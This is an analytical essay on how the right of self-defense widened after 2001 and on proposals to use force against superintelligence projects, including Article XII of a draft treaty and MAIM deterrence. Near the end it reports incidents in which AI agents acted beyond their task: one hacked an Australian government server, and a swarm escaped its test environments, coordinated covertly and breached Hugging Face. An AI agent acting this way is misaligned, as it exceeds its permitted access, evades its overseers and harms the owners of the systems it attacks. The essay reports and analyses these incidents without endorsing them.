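American presidents also needed authority under domestic law, and for most of these wars they relied on one sentence of a resolution that Congress passed on September 14, 2001. It authorized force against those who "planned, authorized, committed, or aided" the September 11 attacks, or who "harbored such organizations or persons". The resolution named no enemy or country and set no end date. Only one member of Congress voted against it.

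Successive administrations read this text as allowing them to fight "associated forces", a phrase it does not contain. They applied it to al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen and to al-Shabaab in Somalia. In 2014 the Obama administration applied it to Islamic State, although al-Qaeda had disowned the group. The administration argued that Islamic State had grown out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq and had been fighting Americans for years. By December 2016 the White House was listing Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Yemen, Somalia and Libya as places where the United States was using force under the authorization.

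Brown University's Costs of War project found in 2021 that presidents had cited the authorization for operations of some kind in 22 countries. The project's *The True Costs of the Post-9/11 Wars* (2026) counts at least 78 countries in 2023. That total includes every counterterrorism operation and program, even those that civilian departments run for military purposes, so it does not mean that the United States was fighting in 78 countries.

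The authorization is domestic law, so it cannot give the United States any right against Syria or Pakistan. But it grew in much the same way as the international claim. Lawyers extended a text about one attack to groups that had not existed in 2001, and Congress rarely objected.

By 2025 the executive branch no longer thought it needed even that text. Congress has not authorized the boat strikes, and in October 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against a resolution to end them. As the 60-day limit in the War Powers Resolution approached, the administration told Congress that the strikes were not "hostilities", although it was also claiming to be in an armed conflict. CNN outlined the Justice Department's opinion to Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, who said that if it was as broad as it seemed, the president alone could decide on a war "far broader than what Congress authorized after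 the attacks on 9/11".

### Deaths, displacement and spending

Costs of War has produced the most widely cited figures on what followed September 11. The table gives its main estimates.

| Measure | Estimate | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct deaths, to 2023 | 905,000–940,000 | Soldiers, militants and civilians killed by war violence |
| Civilians among them | 409,000–432,000 | Killed by any side |
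| Indirect deaths, to 2023 | 3.6–3.8 million | Deaths from disease, hunger and other effects of war |
| People displaced, to 2020 | 37 million | 8 million refugees and 29 million people displaced within their own countries |
| American spending, 2001–2022 | $8 trillion | Includes veterans' care for decades to come |

The project compiles direct deaths country by country, mainly for Afghanistan, Pakistan, Iraq, Syria and Yemen. The count includes people killed by the Taliban, Islamic State and local governments. For Syria, the project tries to count only deaths from the fight against Islamic State, but Forever Wars' *Over 900,000 People Dead, a ‘Vast Undercount,’ and $8 Trillion Looted* says the figure very likely also includes killings by Assad's forces or by Russia.

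The estimate of indirect deaths is much less certain. In *How Death Outlives War*, Stephanie Savell, the project's director, multiplied the direct deaths by four, an average that a group of experts had proposed in 2008 for contemporary conflicts. Researchers would ideally compare death rates before and during a war, but Afghanistan last attempted a census in 1979, and Iraq had no reliable baseline after years of sanctions.

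That group had found between three and fifteen indirect deaths for each direct one in most conflicts since the early 1990s. Applied to the same direct deaths, that range would give 2.7 million to 14 million indirect deaths. The published range of 3.6 to 3.8 million is narrow because it reflects uncertainty about direct deaths but not about the ratio. Studies of particular wars imply lower ratios, with half an indirect death for each direct one in a survey of Iraq and one and a half in a UN study of Yemen. Savell thinks both may be underestimates and that the true ratio is probably higher than four in Afghanistan and Yemen.

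She examines the toll of these wars "whoever the combatant", together with sanctions, drought and bad government, and does not try to divide the blame. Afghan malnutrition, for example, rose sharply after American troops left in 2021. The total is a reasonable rough measure of the deaths surrounding the post-2001 wars, but it would be wrong to cite it as the number of people the United States killed.

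Displacement raises a similar problem. TRANSCEND Media Service's *The U.S. ‘War on Terror’ Has Displaced 37 Million People* (2020) reports that critics accepted American responsibility for starting the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq but doubted American responsibility in the other six countries in the estimate, including Syria and the Philippines, where the United States had a less central role in the fighting.

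Budget figures for the wars differ because analysts count different things. In June 2014 Neta Crawford, a Costs of War scholar, estimated the cost at $4.4 trillion. Later that year the Congressional Research Service put it at $1.6 trillion. According to Financial Advisor, the official count left out disabled veterans' lifetime care, interest on borrowing and growth in the ordinary defense budget. Veterans' care is plainly a cost of war, but growth in the ordinary defense budget is harder to attribute, because some of it might have happened in peacetime.

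In the newest campaign, the boat strikes and the Venezuela operation cost at least $4.7 billion between August 2025 and March 2026, according to Homestead and Kavanagh's *Budgetary Costs of U.S. Military Operations in Venezuela, the Caribbean* (2026). Savell's *Reflecting on 25 Years of Forever Wars Post-9/11* (2026) treats both the strikes and the operation as products of the counterterrorism argument that began in 2001.

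### How many civilians the air strikes killed

Drone strikes allow a closer comparison between official and independent counts. In July 2016 the American director of national intelligence reported that 473 strikes outside war zones such as Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria had killed between 2,372 and 2,581 combatants and between 64 and 116 civilians in the seven years from January 2009. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a nonprofit newsroom in London, counted 380 to 801 civilian deaths for the same period.

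The government said it had intelligence outsiders lacked and that militants sometimes spread false reports of civilian deaths. Both points may be true, but the government did not break its totals down by strike or even by country, so nobody could compare the two lists case by case. President Obama ordered officials to publish these totals every year, and President Trump ended the requirement in 2019.

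The gap between official and independent death counts is wider for the air campaign against Islamic State, which mostly used piloted aircraft. The American-led coalition has acknowledged about 1,400 civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria. Airwars, a monitoring group in London, puts the likely number above 8,000.

Official counts can be wrong. On August 29, 2021, during the withdrawal from Kabul, an American drone hit a car that officers believed was carrying a bomb. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the strike "righteous". After reporters traced the driver, who worked for an American aid group, the Pentagon admitted that it had killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Reporters would have found it much harder to check the official account of a strike in a remote part of Yemen or Somalia.

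### Which costs belong to the legal change

Not all of this resulted from a wider reading of self-defense. The United States would almost certainly have invaded Afghanistan after September 11 whatever other states thought of Article 51. It had already bombed al-Qaeda there in 1998. Iraq accounts for roughly a third of the direct deaths in the project's 2021 count, and the governments that invaded it in 2003 used old Security Council resolutions to justify the invasion. American aircraft returned to Iraq in 2014 at the Iraqi government's request.

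Other large items have causes separate from the wider right of self-defense. Yemen's recognized government invited the Saudi-led coalition that intervened against the Houthis in 2015. Many of the deaths in Pakistan came from its army's campaigns and from militant attacks. Syria was already in a civil war.

The operations most likely to have depended on the wider right are those conducted without the host state's consent against groups that no state had sent. They include the strikes on Islamic State in Syria, some of the drone strikes, and the cross-border attacks by Turkey, Iran and Pakistan. Only some of the civilian deaths from air strikes that Airwars records occurred in Syria. The civilians killed in operations that depended on the wider right therefore probably number in the thousands, which is a serious loss of life but far below the totals people usually quote for the war on terror.

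Even these operations might have happened without the wider right. The United States began bombing Syria when few governments accepted its legal argument, and Turkey had been raiding Iraq since long before 2001. The law had a more visible effect on allies such as the Netherlands and Britain, which at first confined their strikes to Iraq. A more permissive reading removed an obstacle for such governments, though it affected the size of the coalition more than whether there was a war.

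The boat strikes are the hardest case to link to the post-2001 legal change, because almost no independent lawyer thinks the changed law permits them. One could say that the change did not cause them and that the administration simply broke the rules. But the campaign needed officers willing to fire, and they received a secret legal opinion that used familiar terms. That opinion would have been much harder to write without two decades of practice in treating armed groups as wartime enemies wherever they were found.

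### The benefits

The strongest argument for the wider right is that it helped destroy Islamic State's rule. In 2014 the group overran more than 30 percent of Syria and Iraq, according to Scharf. It enslaved Yazidi women and children and used its territory to plan attacks abroad. By March 2019 it had lost its last village. Iraq consented to the fighting on its side of the border, so only the campaign in Syria depended on self-defense without consent. Raqqa, the group's capital, was in Syria, so a campaign that stopped at the border would have left the group a refuge.

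Assad and his Russian allies might eventually have retaken the area from Islamic State, though they gave priority to fighting other rebels and would hardly have spared civilians. The coalition won, but Amnesty International and Airwars documented more than 1,600 civilian deaths from the battle for Raqqa in 2017. Islamic State also survived the loss of its territory, and its Afghan branch killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow in March 2024.

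Officials also credit strikes with disrupting plots, a claim outsiders can seldom check. When the United States bombed the Khorasan Group in Syria in September 2014, officials at first said the group was close to carrying out an attack. Within days, other officials were telling reporters that the plotting was aspirational, with no concrete plan.

Better evidence comes from al-Qaeda itself. In letters that American troops took from his house, Osama bin Laden advised his men to leave Pakistan's Waziristan region because of the danger from aircraft. The drones were evidently making it harder for al-Qaeda to operate. But Pakistani leaders had privately agreed to some of the drone strikes, so not all of the benefit can be attributed to a right to act without consent.

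Britain's Parliament conducted a rare independent review of a drone strike. In August 2015 a British drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State in Syria whom the government accused of directing plots in Britain. A parliamentary committee that saw the intelligence agreed in 2017 that he posed a very serious threat. It also complained that ministers had withheld documents it needed to judge how they had decided to kill him.

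A third defense of the wider right is that governments still had to justify their use of force in legal terms, because a state that invokes self-defense has to claim that it meets the conditions. Critics of the boat strikes could say precisely what the American claim lacked because earlier American governments had spelled out what an armed attack was. Some of America's partners shared the critics' judgment and withheld intelligence.

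The conditions did much less to restrain the states using force. The American government never accepted the requirement of a mass attack, Turkey ignored it, and Israel destroyed the host state's army in Syria. Scharf himself asked in 2016 whether the possibility of abuse would "ultimately outweigh" the benefits of weakening Islamic State. The benefits look substantial for the campaign in Syria alone, but much smaller when weighed against everything later governments have justified in similar terms, especially since some of them faced no danger comparable to Islamic State.

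### Objecting when rivals make the same claim

In January 2024 the State Department condemned Iran for violating the borders of three neighbors within a few days. Two weeks earlier the United States had killed a militia commander in Baghdad and called it self-defense, over the Iraqi government's protests. The cases differed, because the militia had been attacking American troops whom Iraq had invited. But Washington could no longer object simply that Iran had bombed a group in another country without permission. It had to argue about whether the threat to Iran was real and whether Iran's response was justified.

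Turkey's 2019 operation put the United States in the same position. The White House called the attack "a bad idea" and did not endorse it, while the European Union condemned it and the Arab League called it an invasion. The United States had endorsed the test Turkey was using, and it criticized the operation on policy grounds.

The boat strikes may also weaken American objections to treating economic sanctions as an armed attack. Other countries have at times made that claim, and the United States has always answered that an armed attack means armed violence. Anderson and Orpett ask whether, if selling drugs now qualifies, selling tobacco does too, or imposing sanctions that keep food or medicine from a population. The United States is the world's third-largest tobacco exporter. A government that wanted to use force against American interests could begin its argument from American documents.

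This damage is limited. The General Assembly voted overwhelmingly against Russia despite the charge of hypocrisy, and Mexico or Brazil can object to any of these operations without contradicting themselves. The governments that endorsed the wider right lose the most, because they can now object only by disputing whether there was an attack, what the host state knew, or whether it had a chance to act. The state that carried out the strike often holds most of the evidence on those questions.

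## Arguments already made for force against AI development

Some researchers and strategists now apply the language of self-defense to AI, as governments have applied it to armed groups, Iran's nuclear program and suspected drug boats. Their concern is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. They fear that the first state to build it could dominate the others, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. A few propose a legal right to use force against projects to build superintelligence. Others say less about the law and predict that states will sabotage such projects.

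### Article XII of a draft agreement

The most explicit proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence. The halt is meant to cover every country, because a single country that refused could continue alone.

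Article XII of their draft, on "Protective Actions", declares that the development of superintelligence "anywhere on earth, would be a threat to all Parties". It then invokes a right of self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter and "as longstanding precedent", and adds that self-defense "may require pre-emptive actions" because of the scale and speed of the threat.

The "longstanding precedent" supports only self-defense in general, which nobody disputes. The article cites no authority for extending it to pre-emptive action. Its argument for that extension depends on how terrible and how fast the danger would be, much as the White House argued in 2002 that a greater threat strengthens the case for acting early.

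A single member state may act if it has "credible evidence" that a "State or other actor" is working toward superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or "imminently intends" to. The imminence test applies to a research project rather than an attack, although the project might take years, fail, or never lead to an attack on anyone.

The agreement sets fairly low limits. It bans training an AI model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, a limit that some models had already passed by 2025. It also bans keeping computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Breaking one of these rules would justify force only if the activity were also "aimed at" superintelligence, but a foreign government would often have to infer that aim from the chips and research it had detected.

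The article permits cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips, military attacks on AI hardware and the physical disabling of facilities. Force should be a last resort, after steps such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". This exception could easily leave the rule with little effect, since the drafters justify the whole article by the speed of the danger.

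Other limits are stricter. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and it may not be a pretext for regime change or taking territory. The acting state must publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. An Executive Council then reviews the action. The council's first members would be the United States and China, which are also the two states best able to carry out such an attack.

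States that join the agreement promise not to treat a protective action as aggression and not to retaliate. This resembles advance consent, although it is doubtful that a government can validly consent to an unspecified future bombing. A treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that has not accepted it, and Article 103 of the UN Charter ranks UN members' Charter obligations above their other treaty obligations. An attack on a state outside the agreement would therefore be lawful only if the existing right of self-defense or the Security Council allowed it.

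A state that left the agreement could still face force under Article XII if it later worked toward superintelligence. To withdraw, a state must give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters.

A second version, Article XII of the proposed treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same claim about Article 51 in almost identical words. The two versions differ mainly in oversight. In the website version, the treaty's agency certifies that a dangerous project has ended, and the Executive Council reports its reviews to a conference of all the parties. The paper's version leaves certification to the coalition and does not mention a report to a conference. This would give smaller members less chance to question an action by the United States or China.

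### The precedents for Article XII

Scher and colleagues write in their notes that states can protect themselves "regardless of precedent", but they also list earlier cases. The table gives each case's legal basis and what it contributes to the argument for a state's right to attack an AI project.

| Precedent | Legal basis | Support for force by one state |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter VII of the UN Charter | Decision of the Security Council | None without the Council |
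| UN sanctions on Iran's nuclear program | Decisions of the Security Council | None, as they did not involve force |
| UN sanctions on North Korea, 2006 | Decision of the Security Council | None, for the same reason |
| American and British bombing of Iraq, 1998 | Iraq's breach of Security Council resolutions | Weak, since the claim was not self-defense |
| Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, 2010 | None publicly claimed | Weak, since no state defended it as lawful |
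| Israeli and American strikes on Iran, June 2025 | Collective self-defense in the American letter; none expressly stated in Israel's | Some, but many states condemned the strikes |

Only the June 2025 strikes on Iran come close to what Article XII would allow. But the United States justified them partly by citing Iran's past attacks, and a state whose companies train AI models may have no such record. The argument that a state may use force in its last window of opportunity to prevent an attack would help the drafters more than most of their examples, though it originally required an adversary already able and committed to attack.

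The drafters' list omits Israel's 1981 bombing of the Osirak reactor, which the Security Council unanimously condemned. The bombing is closer to what Article XII describes than any case they cite, because Israel destroyed a single facility to stop a technology from maturing.

The change after September 11 supports a different part of Article XII, its coverage of private developers as well as states, because most governments now accept that a non-state actor can commit an armed attack. A government might therefore argue that another state was unwilling or unable to stop a reckless company. But the unwilling-or-unable test applies after a non-state group has attacked, and training a model is not an attack.

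The article also does not expressly require the acting state to ask the host government itself to deal with the project, a step that Deeks considered central to that test. A separate dispute procedure, assured only to members, requires an accused state to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), published that March, describes a form of deterrence in which a state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance is met with preventive sabotage by rivals". The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centers. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, Eric Schmidt is a former chief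 executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the AI data company Scale AI.

The theory assumes that AI systems will at some point take over AI research and design their own successors. The leading country might then pull far ahead of its rivals within months or years. Its rivals could not trust a promise to use that lead peacefully, so they would prefer to wreck its AI project before that happened. They could probably do so, because the largest data centers are hard to hide or bury and AI companies' security is poor. Knowing this, the leading country would hold back from seeking such a lead.

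Nuclear deterrence depends on a threat to retaliate after an attack, when a state has a clear claim to self-defense. Under MAIM, the sabotage comes before anyone has used the AI against another country. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, acknowledge this difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear program.

They also argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war", and that a threat to sabotage the project can be a "proportionate and justifiable response". They do not mention the UN Charter or explain how such a project would amount to an armed attack. "Act of war" is an older expression that the Charter does not use. The International Court of Justice held in *Nicaragua* that the only rules limiting a state's armaments are those the state has accepted. A government that built a dominant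 weapon and threatened others with it might breach the ban on threats of force, but the threat would not be an armed attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and they predict that governments will have little difficulty justifying sabotage once security officials understand superintelligence. This is a political forecast, and whether the law could come to accept that justification is a separate question.

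### Objections to MAIM

Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research organization RAND, and his colleagues called threats of this kind "unilateral and coercive", as Hendrycks and Khoja quote them. They warned that a state with poor intelligence about a rival's progress might attack too early and start a wider conflict. They also doubted that the threat would work. A government that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well continue.

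Hendrycks and Khoja reply that Rehman's group "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They see the bid for total dominance as the coercive act and the threat of sabotage as a way to preserve a balance. They attribute the danger of escalation to the race for superintelligence. They argue that states could reduce that danger by agreeing on inspections, discussing where their limits lie and starting with milder sabotage. Even a determined rival would have to spend money protecting its data centers, which would slow it down.

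Their answer on escalation is partly convincing, because frightened governments might attack AI projects even if nobody had written about MAIM. Their answer on coercion assumes the point in dispute. A foreign government that saw a large data center would have to decide whether it served a bid for domination, a commercial product or a defense against someone else's bid. If China and the United States both had such projects, each could call the other's project aggression and its own sabotage of that project self-defense.

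AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* develops the worry about evidence, arguing that rivals cannot see each other's progress clearly enough. David Abecassis, who helped draft Article XII, thinks the step from automated research to superintelligence could take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put this step at months or years.

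Neither estimate makes it easy to claim self-defense. If the change takes days, a state would have to attack before automated research had begun, based on a guess about its rival's intentions. If it takes years, there is time to negotiate or go to the Security Council, so it is harder to argue that force is necessary.

Other critics, including Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that MAIM describes how states will behave. He and his colleague Oscar Delaney have questioned whether any country could gain a decisive lead while China and the United States are only months apart.

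In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimated the probability of each step in the theory. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gave a 60% chance that China would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. The chance of bombing is much lower, because his list of possible actions starts with cyberattacks, which he regards as already normal between states. He considers physical strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects far outside current norms.

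*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) also considers war over AI unlikely. It examines AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, and concludes that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly than to prevent someone else's. An attack to preserve a monopoly would be very hard to present as self-defense, since the attacker would be the one seeking dominance.

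Some strategists propose ways to live with a rival's progress. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, assurances and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want the United States to become harder to disrupt, without slowing its own technology. If these measures worked, they would weaken any legal argument for force, because a state that can withstand a rival's breakthrough has another way to defend itself.

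### When sabotage becomes a use of force

A state needs to invoke self-defense only if it uses force, and many forms of sabotage don't count as force. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the American lawyers Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen consider whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data China uses to train AI. They think such "data poisoning" would probably not be a use of force, because it would make the resulting AI unreliable without breaking anything or hurting anyone.

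Sabotage below that threshold can still be unlawful, because a state may not coerce another in matters that international law leaves to each government. Corn and Jensen therefore argue that the legality of data poisoning depends largely on what the saboteur is trying to achieve. If the United States meant to dictate China's choices, the operation might be a prohibited intervention. They conclude that a carefully limited operation could avoid this.

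Governments also disagree about whether a cyber intrusion can violate sovereignty even without coercion. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, describes the trade-off they face. A strict rule would protect a country's AI systems from foreign intrusion but also restrict its cyber operations abroad.

Whether sabotage counts as force depends mainly on its physical effects. Many lawyers consider Stuxnet a use of force because it destroyed equipment, though Corn and Jensen note that no state has officially said so. Malicious code that shut down a data center's cooling and burned out its chips would raise the same question. A missile that destroyed the data center would plainly be a use of force against the state where the building stood, even if a private company owned it.

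If the destruction is grave enough to be an armed attack, the state that was building the AI also gains a right of self-defense. The saboteur could then rely on self-defense only by showing that the AI project was itself an armed attack or an imminent one. Corn and Jensen consider China's AI development "extremely unlikely" to meet that standard. They were writing about strategic competition in general, so they do not directly address the claim about superintelligence, but their conclusion shows how far that claim is from the usual legal view.

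### Force on the strength of an AI forecast

People can also cite technology as a reason to loosen the law when the feared attack does not involve AI. In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity* (2022), Grimal and Pollard propose that AI systems should one day be able to authorize force against threats that are not imminent. They call their conclusion "undeniably controversial".

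Grimal and Pollard's argument concerns necessity, which requires that force be a last resort. Suppose an AI system predicts in 2021 that an attack will come in 2029. Under existing law, a state could hardly call force in 2021 a last resort, since it would have eight years to try something else. Grimal and Pollard imagine a machine that has calculated every move by both sides, as a chess program does. If it found that force would be the only option left in 2029, the state could treat that requirement as already met and act sooner, when force would do less harm.

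They also require the system to first identify a threat that breaches the Charter and poses a "clear and present danger". It may choose only military targets, may not cause excessive civilian harm, and must consider the aftermath, including whether the country could rebuild. They test the idea on two imaginary nuclear-armed enemies, Europa and Hegemone. Hegemone has launched cyberattacks, massed troops and warned Europa to "be prepared". Even so, they conclude that a first strike by Europa would probably be unlawful today.

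Grimal and Pollard concede that no machine can yet predict events so well, and that the real world has far more variables than a chessboard. Better forecasting would not remove a further weakness in their proposal. They expect people to accept a system's predictions even without knowing how it reached them. Other governments then could not check those predictions, and the state under attack could not prove that it would have behaved differently in 2029.

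They also suggest that states already practice a form of pre-emptive self-defense through propaganda and other attempts to influence their enemies. But most propaganda is not force and needs no justification under Article 51, so states' tolerance of it is poor evidence that they would accept bombing based on the same forecast.

### What governments have claimed

No government appears to have publicly claimed a right to use force against another country for developing AI. Governments have attacked and threatened data centers, but they cited military use or retaliation as their reasons.

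On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged, possibly by a drone aimed at something else. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, Iranian state television said the purpose was "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. The broadcaster did not object to AI development itself.

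Iran's later threats followed the same pattern. On March 31 the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces, named 18 companies as potential targets. They accused American technology and AI companies of helping to select and track people for assassination, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026). Three days later a Guards general threatened to strike OpenAI's Stargate campus, a $30 billion data center project in Abu Dhabi, if the United States bombed Iranian power and desalination plants (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

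On April 6, a strike also damaged a data center at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran that supported Iran's AI platform, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). Israel had said it would attack alleged military infrastructure within Iranian universities. According to Arab Times' *Airstrike Hits Tehran’s Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems* (2026), a Sharif professor told the Associated Press that the university was "a purely academic institution". A week before the Sharif strike, Israel had justified a strike on another Tehran university by citing weapons research and the university's links to the Revolutionary Guards, according to Arab News' *Israeli army says struck Tehran university run by Iran Guards* (2026).

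These claims fall under the law on how states fight during an armed conflict. Under that law, Just Security explains, a data center is a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A center that trains or runs AI for an enemy's forces can meet this test, but one that only trained such a system in the past does not. A government already at war could therefore bomb some AI projects without claiming any new right of self-defense.

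## Whether an AI emergency could change the law as quickly

No government has yet claimed that another country's AI development gives it a right to use force in peacetime. An emergency might prompt such a claim, as the September 11 attacks did for force against armed groups. How other governments responded would depend heavily on what had happened. Three cases cover most of what people fear:

- An armed group in a weak state kills thousands of people abroad in an attack that depends on AI.
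- A nuclear-armed permanent member of the Security Council trains a system that its rivals fear, but attacks nobody.
- A company, or an AI system it built, does serious harm abroad that its own government did not order and has not stopped.

The table lists seven factors that helped widen the right of self-defense after 2001 and estimates whether each would help again in an AI emergency. The ratings are rough judgments that assume a government openly claims self-defense.

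| What helped after 2001 | Armed group's attack | Rival state's AI project | Runaway company or system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering event: about 3,000 deaths in one morning | Likely to work | Likely to fail | Unknown |
| Proof of authorship: evidence shown to allies within three weeks | Unknown | Likely to fail | Unknown |
| Security Council endorsement: self-defense recognized within a day | Likely to work | Likely to fail | Likely to fail |
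| Power of the target state: a weak regime with almost no allies | Likely to work | Likely to fail | Likely to fail |
| New vocabulary: "unwilling or unable", a broader "imminent" | Likely to work | Unknown | Unknown |
| Silence of most other states | Likely to work | Likely to fail | Unknown |
| Scholarly support | Likely to work | Likely to fail | Unknown |

### An attack by an armed group

Suppose a group in a country with a weak government uses an AI model to design a pathogen, releases it abroad and kills several thousand people. The victim state could make the same legal arguments as after a bombing. The Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* describes the common view that international law is "technologically neutral", meaning that it applies whatever tools an attacker uses. Whether something counts as an armed attack depends on its scale and effects, and thousands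 of deaths would be enough on almost any reading. The same would probably hold if the group had used AI to sabotage a chemical plant through a cyberattack, since most states that have taken a position accept that cyberattacks can trigger the right of self-defense.

The Security Council would probably respond quickly, because its members know how to agree on terrorism. On September 11, 2026, they met to mark 25 years since the attacks, with briefings on militants' use of AI and drones. According to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), they were about to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks over its references to particular groups and to new technology. If they struggled to agree on technology in a commemorative statement, they might say little about AI after an attack. But they could recognize self-defense without mentioning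 AI, by repeating the words they used in 2001.

Responsibility would be harder to prove in an AI emergency than it was after September 11. Investigators might need months to show that an outbreak was deliberate, and hackers can leave traces that point to somebody else. In 2001, the Security Council's members recognized the right of self-defense before anyone had established who was responsible. If they did so again, the victim might have political support for a war before it knew who had attacked it.

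AI would add a new problem, because the group might have downloaded a model published by a Chinese or American company and run it on rented servers in a third country. Under the *Nicaragua* judgment, even supplying weapons to rebels is not an armed attack, so publishing a model could hardly be one. But the victim might claim that the country hosting the servers was unwilling or unable to stop the group from using them. That would stretch the idea of a safe haven from a training camp to a data center whose owner may not know who the customer is.

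Governments could accept this extension within weeks, since it builds on claims they have heard for years. But it would be a weak precedent for action against AI development, because it would concern people who used AI to kill, and most AI developers have not attacked anyone.

### A rival's AI project

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how other countries might react if the United States seemed about to build AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks. Patell and Guest doubt that such a system would necessarily let one country dominate the rest. But a foreign government might believe that it would, fear for its country's survival, and accept even a risk of nuclear war to prevent it.

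Patell and Guest list three things a rival may be unsure of: whether AI can produce that kind of dominance, whether the United States is on course to get it, and whether Americans would use it to destroy their adversaries. They welcome this uncertainty because a doubtful rival is easier to reassure. But it would seriously hamper a government that wanted to claim self-defense, which would have to convince others on all three points before anyone had come to harm. In 2001 the United States had to show who had carried out an attack, which is much easier to prove than what a rival will do with a machine it has not finished.

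The attacker would also struggle to name a rule the project had broken, because international law limits a state's armaments only where that state has agreed. *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* (Lubin, 2025) criticizes the law on force more broadly for covering the start and conduct of war while neglecting the peacetime preparations that shape both. Lubin may well be right that this is a defect, but states have not yet fixed it. Even if they adopted a rule on AI development, breaking it would not by itself permit force.

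A permanent member could veto any resolution endorsing an attack on its own AI project. That member's supporters could then seek a condemnation of the attack in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, as Ukraine's supporters did in 2022. The only collective statement after the attack might therefore be a condemnation.

Other governments would not stay quiet either. Those that tolerated the strikes on Iran could point to its long record of violence, and they risked little by saying nothing about the law. But a missile attack on a data center in China or the United States could start a nuclear war. The state under attack would certainly protest and claim that its own reply was self-defense. Article XII of the draft treaty on superintelligence would help the attacker only if the target had joined the treaty.

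Most of this would also apply to a weaker country's project, except for the veto and the danger of nuclear retaliation. A small state that collected enough chips to frighten both the United States and China would be much more exposed than either.

### A company or system beyond its government's control

In June 2026 the American company OpenAI was testing an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, and asked it to find figures on Australia's spending on medicines. The agent broke into a statistics service of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and gained enough access to write files to the server. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) dates the break-in to June 18 and notes that OpenAI says it discovered it only on August 11, 54 days later.

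The Australian government learned of the break-in almost three months after it happened, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026). The government found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "obviously unacceptable", and OpenAI apologized. The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* describes the incident as perhaps the first time that a leading AI model has hacked a state's systems of its own volition.

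The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) summarizes an account by the UN's scientific panel on AI of a second episode that July. In that account, a swarm of OpenAI agents escaped from their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorized message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

Neither incident came close to the scale of an armed attack. But suppose an agent shut down another country's power grid in winter and thousands of people died. Lawyers would first disagree about whether an attack nobody intended can count as an armed attack. France has said that a cyberattack must be a "deliberate, offensive and malicious action" to trigger self-defense, which seems to exclude accidents. In International Law Studies' symposium *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026),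 Katie Johnston argues instead that the definition of an armed attack doesn't require fault or intention, so an attack caused by a person's or a machine's mistake can still qualify.

International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) predicts that the law will move toward her position. Nobody can reliably reconstruct the intentions behind a partly autonomous system, so lawyers would judge an operation by its effects and by what its makers could reasonably foresee. This standard makes sense for deciding who should pay for the damage, but it is more dangerous as grounds for war, because a state could then lawfully bomb a country in response to a software failure.

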